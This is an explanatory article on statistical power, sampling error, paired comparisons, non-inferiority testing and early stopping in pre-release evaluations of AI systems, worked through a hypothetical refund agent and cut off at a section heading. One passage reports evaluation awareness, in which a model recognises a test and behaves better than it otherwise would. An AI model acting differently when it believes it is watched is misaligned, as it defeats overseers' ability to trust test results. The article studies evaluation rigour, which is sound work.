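# Statistical Power and the Limits of Replication in Evaluating AI Systems Before Release

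## What a test before release has to show, and why data are short

An evaluation of an AI system is an experiment in which evaluators give the system questions or tasks, score its answers, and use the scores to judge how it will behave on new work. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, while others look for unwanted behaviour. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, says developers usually test, fix the problems they find and test again before deciding whether to release.

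Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Replication means repeating a study with fresh data to see whether the result recurs. Both need data, which are usually scarce before a release, and this limits what a pre-release test can show.

### The refund agent

Suppose a firm has an AI agent that handles refund requests. An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write. This one reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the firm's policy, and pays or declines the refund. The firm has built a new version and must decide whether to release it. Its experts have written 60 test tasks in 15 groups of 4. The tasks in each group are variants of one situation, such as a parcel that never arrived. The old version completes 42 of the 60 tasks, and the new version completes 48.

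The firm most fears paying the wrong person, and it wants to keep that below 1 in 10,000 requests. It expects 2 million requests a month, so a version that failed at exactly that rate would still pay the wrong person about 200 times a month. The fear is realistic. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the models studied, based on transcripts from a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench.

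The firm therefore needs to know whether the new version is better at the job and whether it pays the wrong person rarely enough. The 60 tasks help answer the first question but hardly help with the second. A version that paid the wrong person once in 1,000 requests, ten times the acceptable rate, would still have about a 94% chance of making no such error in 60 tasks.

### What the 60 tasks estimate

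An item is one question or task in a test set. A trial is one attempt by the system at one item, or one request that it handles in use. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same system can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation for agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A score from a single run moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and scores still varied at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from word choice. The refund firm ran one trial per item for each version, and a second run of the new version might well complete 46 tasks, or 50.

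The estimand is the exact quantity that the evaluators want to estimate. People often skip defining it, which causes trouble because a score of "48 out of 60" can answer two different questions. The US standards agency NIST separates them in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The refund firm wants generalized accuracy, since no customer will ever send in one of its 60 tasks. The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because it includes the variation from which tasks the experts happened to write. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

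That luck is sampling error, the gap between a test score and the true value that arises because the test contains some items and not others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a large unseen population, which makes the usual textbook formula available. For a pass-or-fail score *s* on *n* items, the standard error, a measure of the typical size of the sampling error, is

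√( *s* (1 − *s*) / *n* ).

For the new version, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or about 5.2 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives a 95% confidence interval, a range computed so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval is about 70% to 90% for the new version and about 58% to 82% for the old one. The difference is 10 points, with an interval from roughly −5 to +25 if the firm treats the two sets of results as independent. The data are therefore consistent with the new version being a little worse than the old one or far better.

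These figures are rough because they ignore how the firm built its test. The 60 tasks are four variants each of 15 situations, and results within such a group, or cluster, tend to go together. If the four variants always passed or failed together, 48 of 60 would amount to 12 of 15, and the new version's interval would stretch from about 60% to 100%. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. But both versions attempted the same tasks, so the firm can compare them task by task, which usually narrows the interval for the difference between them. The firm can't tell by how much from the totals alone. The same totals would result if six tasks went from fail to pass and none went the other way, or if 18 tasks improved and 12 got worse, which would look much more like chance.

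Bias is an error that pushes the result in one direction however many items the test has, and the standard confidence interval does not account for it. Suppose the experts write clear, polite requests, while real customers ramble, forget their order numbers and sometimes lie. The score will then be too high, by as much on 6,000 items as on 60. Sampling error on 6,000 independent items would be a tenth of its present size, so the firm would have a narrow interval around the wrong number. Bias can also come from the grader, an AI model that labels another system's outputs as passing or failing, which may be too lenient. The model under test may also recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would, which researchers call evaluation awareness. NPR reports that Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in settings where the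 models believe nobody is watching.

### False alarms, misses and repeats

A false positive occurs when a test shows a difference that does not exist, which would lead the refund firm to release a version no better than the old one. A false negative occurs when a test misses a real difference, which would lead the firm to shelve an improvement. Researchers usually set their rule so that a false positive happens 5% of the time when there is no difference. They control false negatives much less often. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when there is a real difference.

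Suppose the true success rates are 70% and 80%. With 60 items, and again treating the two sets of results as independent, the firm would detect the improvement about one time in four. The other three times the result would be inconclusive, and it would be a mistake to read that as evidence that the versions are equal. When the test does detect the improvement, it exaggerates it, because the true gap is 10 points and the usual rule counts only an observed gap of about 15 points or more as a detection. For wrong payments, the expensive mistake is to see no failures in a short test and conclude that failures are rare.

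Replication guards against both kinds of luck if the data are fresh. Running the same 60 tasks again averages out the randomness in the agent's wording, but not the luck in which tasks were chosen. A new set of tasks from other experts would test the claim the firm cares about. Outside teams rarely do this for AI systems. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found that 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of that gap will come from differences in set-up, which is itself a problem for anyone using a published score to make a decision.

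### Why data are short

Good test items take a lot of expert time and money to produce. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) lists three requirements for a useful item: the best current models cannot reliably solve it, it has a definite right answer, and a person can write it with reasonable effort. As models improve, fewer tasks meet all three, and few people can write them. Research mathematicians reportedly spent months writing a few hundred problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many subjects, drew on nearly 1,000 contributors and a prize pool of $500,000, according to *EternalMath* (2026), which instead generates problems automatically from theorems. That approach works where a program can check the answer, but less well for a refund dispute, where the right outcome depends on a policy, a customer's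 story and some judgement. Writing four variants of each situation takes less expert time per item, but it gives the firm clustered data.

Some trials happen only once. A company seldom trains a large model a second time just to see how much the result varies, because the second run would cost as much as the first. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which the choice of data sample and the random starting values were enough to change the outcome of benchmark comparisons. With only one run, evaluators cannot tell whether a good result came from the training recipe or from chance. Studies of whether AI helps people do a task are also hard to repeat with the same participants, who are no longer new to the task after the first attempt. Similarly, staff who spend a day posing as fraudsters in a field exercise learn where the weak points are, so they would start a second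 exercise with knowledge they lacked in the first.

Short deadlines also prevent testers from repeating trials. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, NPR reports. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, testing often needs 20 business days or more.

The third shortage is of realistic test conditions, because many of the conditions that matter appear only in use. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine governments and the European Union, advises evaluators to match the prompts, style and complexity of real use as far as practical. The advice is sound, but a test can't reproduce every condition of real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that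 studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results carry over to settings other than the ones tested. No test set reproduces the volume of real use, for example. At 2 million requests a month, the refund agent will handle about 46 a minute, so in the first minute and a half of full use it will meet more requests than its whole test contained. The firm has records of how the old version behaved with real customers, but the new version is a different system. Most of the data that would settle the question of wrong payments will arrive after the firm has decided whether to release the agent.

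### How rarely evaluations use statistics

Most published work has not been careful about uncertainty, even though data are scarce. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing from 2018 to 2024. A team of 29 experts coded the articles. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 17.1% drew even some of their items at random, although the standard error assumes random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

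The 16% figure is somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, which may be closer to actual release decisions. Still, an error of a few points either way would not change the overall conclusion.

More recent counts are higher, though they cover different kinds of paper. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that use AI graders to compare systems. Between 46% and 67% reported some uncertainty, depending on how the papers were coded, but only about one in five stated whether the evaluation had run more than once. In a narrower field, *Typed Decision Models* (2026) found that 12 of 27 papers gave no confidence interval or significance test for their headline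 results. The rise from 16% to these numbers should not be read as a trend, because researchers have different reasons to report an interval when they introduce a benchmark than when they use one to show off a method.

A test can report an interval and still be too small. Anand also estimated the smallest difference that several popular benchmarks can reliably detect when an AI model grades the answers, and compared it with the improvements that papers had claimed. On MT-Bench, the only benchmark that appeared often enough for a direct comparison, all 17 claimed improvements were smaller than the benchmark could reliably detect.

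Cost partly explains the neglect of error bars, especially for agents, because each trial can require a long chain of paid model calls. *FlyAOC* (2026) names five influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, that report single scores without formal intervals. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) answers "No" to a conference checklist's question about error bars and gives the price of repeated runs as the reason. That is a fair excuse for a research paper but a weaker one for a firm about to let an agent send money.

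Official guidance has changed most since the review. In January 2026 NIST published draft practices for automated benchmark tests, acknowledging in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Its report on benchmark and generalized accuracy followed in February. In July the International Network told evaluators to use power analysis when they judge a benchmark, and to weigh the number of items and trials against their budget. These documents help, but they leave gaps for the refund firm, which has an agent to test and 60 items. The International Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers to other documents for tests of agents. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, points out that official bodies now ask for confidence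 intervals, but almost nobody explains which method to use with fewer than 100 items.

### The order of work

The firm can still reach a defensible decision by taking the problems in a sensible order. First it works out how many items and repeated runs it would need to detect a worthwhile improvement. Then it calculates how uncertain its 42 and 48 are, given 15 groups of related tasks, and checks any automated grader against a small set of human labels. It also has to settle what it may conclude from trials it can run only once. For wrong payments, it then asks what a test with no failures can show and whether near failures can help forecast the rare real ones. Replaying past customer conversations through the new version brings the test closer to real use, and a staged release with monitoring brings it closer still. The firm can then combine its earlier evidence with a growing count of requests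 handled without a wrong payment. Finally it writes the case for release, and someone has to judge whether that case is good enough.

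## Deciding how many test items and repeated runs are needed

In a power analysis, evaluators first decide the smallest difference they need to detect, then calculate how many items and trials that requires. If the refund firm does this before running its 60 existing tasks, it will find out whether the required number is beyond its budget before spending the money, while it can still write more tasks or settle for detecting only larger differences.

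They begin by stating the claim precisely enough that data could prove it wrong, such as "The new version completes a larger share of the refund tasks our experts would write than the old one does." This specifies the systems, the measure and the estimand, whereas "The new version is better" would be too loose. Next they choose the smallest difference that matters, which is a business judgement, not a statistical one. Suppose switching versions means retraining support staff and rebuilding the monitoring, so the firm wouldn't switch for a gain of less than 10 percentage points.

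Most researchers accept a 5% false positive rate and aim for 80% power, but the firm can choose other error rates. Raising power to 90% takes about a third more items, which may be worth it to lower the risk of shelving a good version by mistake.

The last input is how much scores vary, which the evaluators have to estimate from earlier data. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, suggest using results on a development set, trends in published results or, if neither is available, moderate assumptions. They also recommend calculating power for a range of plausible values, since any single guess may be wrong. The firm has the old version's results on its own tasks, so it is better placed than most to estimate this variation.

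### Miller's formula, term by term

Miller writes a system's score on an item as *x* + *ε*, where *x* is the probability that the system passes that item and *ε* is the random error in a single trial. Scores vary between items because some items are harder than others, and this variance is Var(*x*). They also vary within an item because the result can change from one trial to the next, and this variance is σ² on average. If the system attempts each of *n* items once, the variance of its overall score is (Var(*x*) + σ²) / *n*. Averaging *K* attempts at each item reduces only the σ² term, so the variance falls to (Var(*x*) + σ²/*K*) / *n*.

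To compare systems A and B on the same items, the evaluators subtract one score from the other item by item. The pass probabilities then contribute a variance of

ω² = Var(*x*A) + Var(*x*B) − 2 Cov(*x*A, *x*B).

The covariance, Cov, is large when both systems find the same items hard. The luck in A's trials has nothing to do with the luck in B's, so the two within-item variances, σA² and σB², simply add. With *K* trials per item for each system, the standard error of the average difference is

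SE = √( (ω² + (σA² + σB²)/*K*) / *n* ).

To keep false positives at 5%, the evaluators count a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 SE. To have 80% power, the true difference δ must sit far enough above that bar that bad luck drags the observed result below it only 20% of the time, which takes another 0.84 SE. So δ = (1.96 + 0.84) SE. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the sample size:

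*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + (σA² + σB²)/*K*) / δ².

The squared factor is about 7.85. Because δ is also squared, halving the difference the firm wants to detect quadruples the number of items needed. Solving the equation for δ gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that a test of a given size will detect with the chosen power.

In Miller's first example, the evaluators want to detect a 3-percentage-point difference. They read the probability of the right answer directly from each model, which removes random variation between runs, and ω² is 1/9. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 items, and Miller concludes that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000.

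This example contains a slip. Miller gets ω² = 1/9 by assuming that pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. Under those assumptions, each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and the test needs about 727 items. A value of 1/9 matches a correlation of one third. The advice about 1,000 items is still sensible, but raising the assumed correlation from one third to one half cuts the number of items needed by a quarter, which is a good reason to measure the correlation.

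### Running both versions on the same items

Pairing helps because of the covariance term. When both systems attempt the same items, an unusually hard item lowers both scores and does not change the difference between them. If each system had its own items, there would be no covariance to subtract.

Suppose the refund agent's two versions have true success rates of 70% and 80%, with one trial per task. A pass-or-fail score with success rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so without pairing the variances sum to 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37. The firm needs 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.10², or about 290 tasks for each version. With 60, the standard error is 7.9 points and the observed gain must reach 15.4 points to be statistically significant, so the firm has a one-in-four chance of detecting a true 10-point gain. Starting from 70%, the minimum detectable effect with 60 unpaired tasks is about 20 points.

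If both versions attempt the same tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance term reduces the variance by 2 × 0.5 × √(0.21 × 0.16) = 0.183, leaving 0.187, and the requirement falls to about 147 tasks. With the existing 60 tasks, power rises to about 43%. This is a large gain for no extra work, but the firm is still more likely than not to miss a real improvement.

| Rise from 70% that the firm wants to detect | Tasks needed, unpaired | Tasks needed, paired (correlation 0.5) |
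|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 147 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 625 |
| 3 points | 3,550 | 1,780 |
| 2 points | 8,080 | 4,040 |

*Approximate figures for 80% power, a 5% false-positive rate, independent tasks and one trial per task for each version.*

A correlation of 0.5 here means that the two versions get different results on about one task in five, with roughly 15% going from fail to pass and 5% from pass to fail. Sabr Research's practical guide, *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*, gives a version of the formula that uses only this disagreement rate. Detecting a rise from 80% to 82% takes 6,039 unpaired items, 4,904 paired items if the systems agree on 75% of them, or 1,372 paired items if they agree on 93%. Two versions of one agent will probably agree more often than two unrelated models, so the firm may need fewer than 147 tasks. It can check this in its task-by-task results.

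Publishing only total scores loses the advantage of pairing, because a paired test needs each model's result on every question. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed the scores of nine models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. After correction for the 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Only the totals were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test, and a paired one might have separated some of those models.

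### Why more trials per item soon stop helping

Miller's second example has 198 items. It keeps ω² at 1/9 and adds a within-item variance of 1/6 for each system. Going from one trial per item to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, in Miller's figures, which cut off the last digit. The formula also gives the values in between, here rounded:

| Trials per item, for each system | Total trials | Minimum detectable effect |
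|---|---|---|
| 1 | 396 | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 792 | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 1,584 | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 3,960 | 7.6 points |
| Unlimited | – | 6.6 points |

The first extra trial per item gains nearly 3 points. All the trials beyond the tenth together gain at most 1 point, because repeats cannot reduce ω², the part of the variance that depends on which items are in the test.

Even this example overstates the benefit of repeated runs. When pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two thirds of a single system's variance lies within items, and real agents seem to be more predictable than that. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a record of experiments with small coding agents, the baseline agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and gave mixed results on 35. Variation within tasks made up 34% of the variance, which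 is the most that unlimited repeats could have removed. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations, the share of variance that lies between items, of 0.59 to 0.95 for models writing code. At those values, unlimited repeats could remove between 5% and 41% of the variance.

Pairing removes much of the variation between items but none of the run-to-run luck within them, so luck makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. Suppose that 34% of each refund version's variance is within tasks, as for the coding agent. After pairing, the within-task part is 0.126 and the between-task part, ω², is only 0.061. Ten trials per task with each version would then give the firm about 80% power with its present 60 tasks if those tasks were independent. They come in related groups of four, so the real power is lower. That design takes 1,200 trials, compared with 294 for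 running 147 tasks once with each version.

For a fixed number of trials, new items always give a more precise comparison than repeats, but they cost money to write. If writing an item costs *c* and running both systems on it once costs *r*, the cheapest design has about √( (*c*/*r*) × (σA² + σB²)/ω² ) trials per item. If a refund task costs 50 times as much to write as to run, that comes to ten trials. The firm can estimate the within-task variance by running the old version twice on every task and halving the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree.

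Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 just to make a model's answers less random. If the model's chances of passing the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always taking its most likely answer makes every item a certain pass or fail. This triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can't reduce it. The setting can also change the score itself. In another of Miller's examples, the true average is 67%, but the model scores 75% at temperature 0.

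Repeats matter more when evaluators care only about a fixed set of tasks, as developers do when they tune an agent against one benchmark, because the only uncertainty then comes from run-to-run variation. With the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 coding tasks, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Evaluating methods in which an agent revises its own set-up takes even more runs, because each attempt at self-improvement can produce a different result. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) compares this variation with the gains claimed in nine papers on such methods. To detect the median gain of 3.4 points with 80% power, researchers would need 5 independent runs per method on the easiest of four benchmarks and 23 on the hardest.

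### Small tests exaggerate what they find

A test with low power can miss real improvements and tends to exaggerate the ones it detects. Card and colleagues brought this warning to language research in 2020 with the example of a 500-item test on which a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one and the two agree 90% of the time. The test's power is about 25%, and when its result is significant, the observed gap averages 1.9 times the true one, or nearly 4 points. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the exaggeration shrinks to a factor of 1.1.

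The refund firm's unpaired test has the same power. If the true gain is 10 points, its statistically significant results will show an average gain of about 20. A manager who relied on such a result to promise customers a 20-point improvement would be disappointed, even though the test had correctly found that the new version was better.

The same thing happened in psychology. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) cites a well-known replication project in which the average effect size was 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications. Low power would produce a drop like this, though it may not explain all of it. In language research, Card and colleagues estimated that SST-2, a popular test of whether a model can tell positive opinions from negative ones, could reliably detect gains of about 1.0 point,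 while the published gains averaged 0.6.

Card and colleagues also describe a way to calculate power when no formula fits. The evaluators write down how they think the data arise, including the true difference, and have a computer simulate thousands of data sets. They run their planned test on each one and count how often it finds the difference. The refund firm could simulate its 15 groups of four tasks, but should do so before collecting results, because power calculated afterwards from the observed gap only restates the result of the significance test.

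### Showing that a new version is no worse

Besides showing an improvement, the firm wants to know that the new version has not become worse at things the old one did safely. Finding no significant difference between the two is not evidence that they are equally safe, though evaluators often treat it that way. The smaller and noisier the test, the more likely it is to produce this result.

In a non-inferiority test, evaluators choose a margin ε, the largest loss they would accept, before seeing any data. They release the new version only if the data rule out a larger loss. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares this rule with a "no detected harm" rule. Let D be the observed change, with standard error σ, and let *z* be 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The non-inferiority rule releases the new version if D − *z*σ ≥ −ε.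 The "no detected harm" rule releases it if D + *z*σ ≥ −ε, so it blocks release only when the data show a loss larger than ε.

The change of sign greatly affects how often a harmful update is released. In their example, an update truly lowers the score by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. This update passes the "no detected harm" rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule 0.08% of the time. More noise makes the first rule even easier to pass.

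Zhang and colleagues also simulated a release check on 32 slices (separate parts of a system's work, such as different languages) with 512 examples each. One slice was slightly worse than the margin allowed. The "no detected harm" rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. With a single slice, the "no detected harm" rule had wrongly released the update 92.7% of the time. Checking more slices raised that rate because the usual correction for many comparisons requires stronger evidence of harm in each slice. The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction because every slice has to pass.

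Choosing the margin is the hard part. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends basing it on a real requirement, such as a service agreement, rather than a round number. Margins vary widely in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points for accuracy comparisons between AI methods. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), a study of an AI detection model, cites CAP-IT, a trial of shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia, which used a margin of 8 points. The observed difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the trial's investigators accepted the reduced treatment as no worse.

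Whether the refund firm's new version passes depends on these choices. The unpaired 95% interval for the 10-point difference starts at −5.4, so with a margin of 5 points the firm narrowly fails to show that the new version is no worse. If it uses a 90% interval, as in CAP-IT, the lower end is −2.9 and the new version passes. Either rule is defensible, but only if the firm picks it before seeing the results.

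A non-inferiority test can also need far more data than a test for a big improvement. If both versions truly succeed 70% of the time, with paired scores correlated at 0.5, the firm needs about 520 tasks for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss. Testing for wrong payments takes much more data. If both versions pay the wrong person once in 20,000 requests, the firm needs about 247,000 requests per version to rule out a rise that would take the new one to its limit of 1 in 10,000.

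When data are short, good updates will fail the check. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with images of handwritten digits, they had to return to the old model every time, although some updates had improved average accuracy. They consider that outcome acceptable because the old model is still available. Their procedure also requires fresh data after a failed attempt. When they simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates on the same test data without any correction, at least one passed 97.5% of the time. A firm that keeps adjusting its agent until it passes the same 60 tasks is doing something similar.

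### Stopping once the estimate is precise enough

All these calculations fix the number of trials in advance, and some of those trials will be wasted. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, released a free program called optstop that determines when to stop a test while it is running. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the method.

The evaluator plans a full test, say 200 items with ten trials each, puts the items in random order and sets a precision target. As results arrive, optstop updates its estimate of the success rate on each item, along with a credible interval, which is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and some starting assumptions. When an item's interval is narrower than the target, optstop skips the rest of that item's trials. At regular points it also fits a model to a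 whole group of items, usually one system's results on one benchmark. The model treats the items' success rates as draws from a common distribution, so the estimates for items with few trials also draw on results from the others. Once the 97% interval for the group's average is less than 5 points wide, optstop ends the test for that group.

Some groups are too noisy to reach the target in reasonable time. For these, optstop tracks the width of the interval over recent updates and stops the test when the width has levelled off. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its full length.

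Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass or fail, a graded scale and a continuous measure) with low, medium and high performance. Pilditch ran all of the roughly 2,000 trials planned for each setting, then compared the full results with those from only the trials optstop would have kept. Optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The average saving was 73% for pass-or-fail scores and 95% for continuous scores, because a single pass or fail carries little information. Using only the kept trials changed scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Analyzed separately, six of the nine settings met a strict standard for equivalence and three were inconclusive. Pilditch calls the results equivalent based on a pooled analysis of all nine.

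Early stopping is riskiest when success is rare. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts may fail the first 50, and an ordinary rule would then end the test with the fairly confident conclusion that the model can't do the task. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of its interval by five before comparing it with the target, which forces it to collect more data. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a true rate of 0.65%. Optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. However, that experiment applied the safeguard to estimates below 10% instead of the usual 1%. The standard setting might not have helped, because the early estimate of 2.7% was above its threshold.

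### When adaptive stopping misleads

The classic error is to keep testing until one system is significantly ahead and then stop. Card and colleagues call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion", because anyone patient enough will get a significant result eventually, even between identical systems. An ordinary 95% confidence interval keeps its promise only if the evaluators fixed the number of trials beforehand. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to stay valid however often the evaluators look and whenever they stop. (Repeated checks of live data after release raise the same problem.)

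The rule in optstop depends on the width of an interval, not on which system is ahead, so it avoids the crudest form of this error. Luck can still affect it, because pass-or-fail intervals are narrowest near 0% and 100%. An early run of passes therefore inflates the estimate and also makes it look precise enough to stop.

The intervals can also be too narrow for the firm's question. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. This is probably mainly because optstop estimates average success on the sampled items, while the simulations checked its intervals against the wider population those items came from. In the simulations, the choice of items added exactly as much variance as the trials did, and an interval that counts only half the variance should contain the true value about 82% of the time. The refund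 firm wants to know about tasks it hasn't written, so it should use optstop to decide how many trials to run per item and calculate its final interval separately.

The order of items matters too. If the first tasks are simple missing-parcel cases and the fraud attempts come last, stopping early will inflate the score. The testing software that optstop plugs into can shuffle items, but evaluators have to turn this option on.

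The savings also depend on the test. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) cut the cost of testing by 80% on a public leaderboard for models that handle images and text, while allowing intervals 2.5 points wide. But *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, notes that evaluators may need almost the whole benchmark to tell two close systems apart. With 60 tasks and one trial each, the refund firm can save very little. If it moves to ten trials per task, it can follow the advice in AISI's *Optimal stopping* and first run optstop alongside a complete test to see what optstop would have skipped.

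The safeguard protects against missing rare successes, but it does nothing when a system succeeds almost every time. If the firm scores each correctly handled request as a pass, the agent will almost always pass, and optstop will stop after too few runs to check properly for wrong payments, the rare failure that the firm fears most. The firm can switch the safeguard on by counting wrong payments as the event to detect, because their rate is near zero. Even then, the safeguard only tightens the target from 5 points to 1 point, which is a hundred times the firm's limit of 1 in 10,000.

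## Calculating uncertainty from a small test set

Once both versions have attempted the 60 tasks, the refund firm has to put a range around each score, and the right range depends on the estimand. In its report AI 800-3, NIST separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and finds that the usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √*n*, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The extra width allows for luck in which items the experts wrote, which is irrelevant when the claim concerns only those items.

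The margins of error for benchmark and generalized accuracy can differ widely. Suppose random variation between runs accounts for 34% of the variance in the new version's scores, as it did for a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks. With one trial per task, the margin around 80% is 5.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 10.1 points for generalized accuracy. Ten trials per task would shrink those margins to 1.9 and 8.4 points. The firm can't calculate the benchmark margin from its present data because it can't measure variation between runs with only one attempt per task. It doesn't need that margin, though, because it wants to estimate generalized accuracy.

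### Where the textbook interval breaks down

All these margins use the normal approximation, which assumes that the average scores from many repeated tests would follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, but for small ones the formula can give absurd answers. A version that passed all 60 tasks would have a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 60), or zero, so its interval would run from 100% to 100%, which would imply that the agent never fails. A version that passed 59 would have an interval reaching 101.6%.

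Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark. They then used simulation to measure how often the usual interval misses the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 in all. They repeated this five times with new random numbers. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each interval contained the right one.

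At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. Smaller sets did worse. These figures are averages over every possible success rate, including rates near 0 and 1, where the approximation is worst, but coverage is no better in the refund firm's case. If the new version's true rate is 80% and the tasks are independent, the usual interval from 60 tasks contains that rate 92.2% of the time. The whole interval lies above the true rate 6.7% of the time and below it only 1.1% of the time, so a firm that relies on it will be too optimistic far more often than too pessimistic.

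### Two better intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps every candidate rate *p* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. It calculates the standard error from *p*, whereas the usual method calculates it from the observed score. Solving for *p* gives, for a score *s* on *n* items with *z* = 1.96:

( *s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

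For 48 of 60 this comes to about 68% to 88%, against 70% to 90% from the usual formula. The whole range has moved towards 50%, which corrects the optimism. With a true rate of 80%, the Wilson interval contains it 96.6% of the time. The old version's 42 of 60 gives 57% to 80%. A perfect score gives 94% to 100%, which is at least a possible answer. (What a firm may conclude from zero failures is a larger subject.)

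The Bayesian method begins with a prior, a statement of how plausible each success rate is before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After the test, the plausible rates follow a standard bell-like curve on the range 0 to 1:

Beta( 1 + passes, 1 + failures ).

For the new version, the posterior distribution is Beta(49, 13), and its middle 95% also runs from about 68% to 88%. The main difference between the two methods is that only the Bayesian one, which gives a credible interval, lets the firm say there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the range.

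Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method over the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary (68% to 89% here). One objection to the Bayesian interval is that it depends on the prior. For example, the firm could get a narrower interval by putting the old version's record into the prior, but that interval would be wrong to the extent that the new version behaves differently. Bowyer and colleagues kept the flat prior and tested it on sets of simulated systems that were mostly very good or mostly very bad. Coverage generally matched or exceeded that of the normal approximation.

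### The difference between the versions

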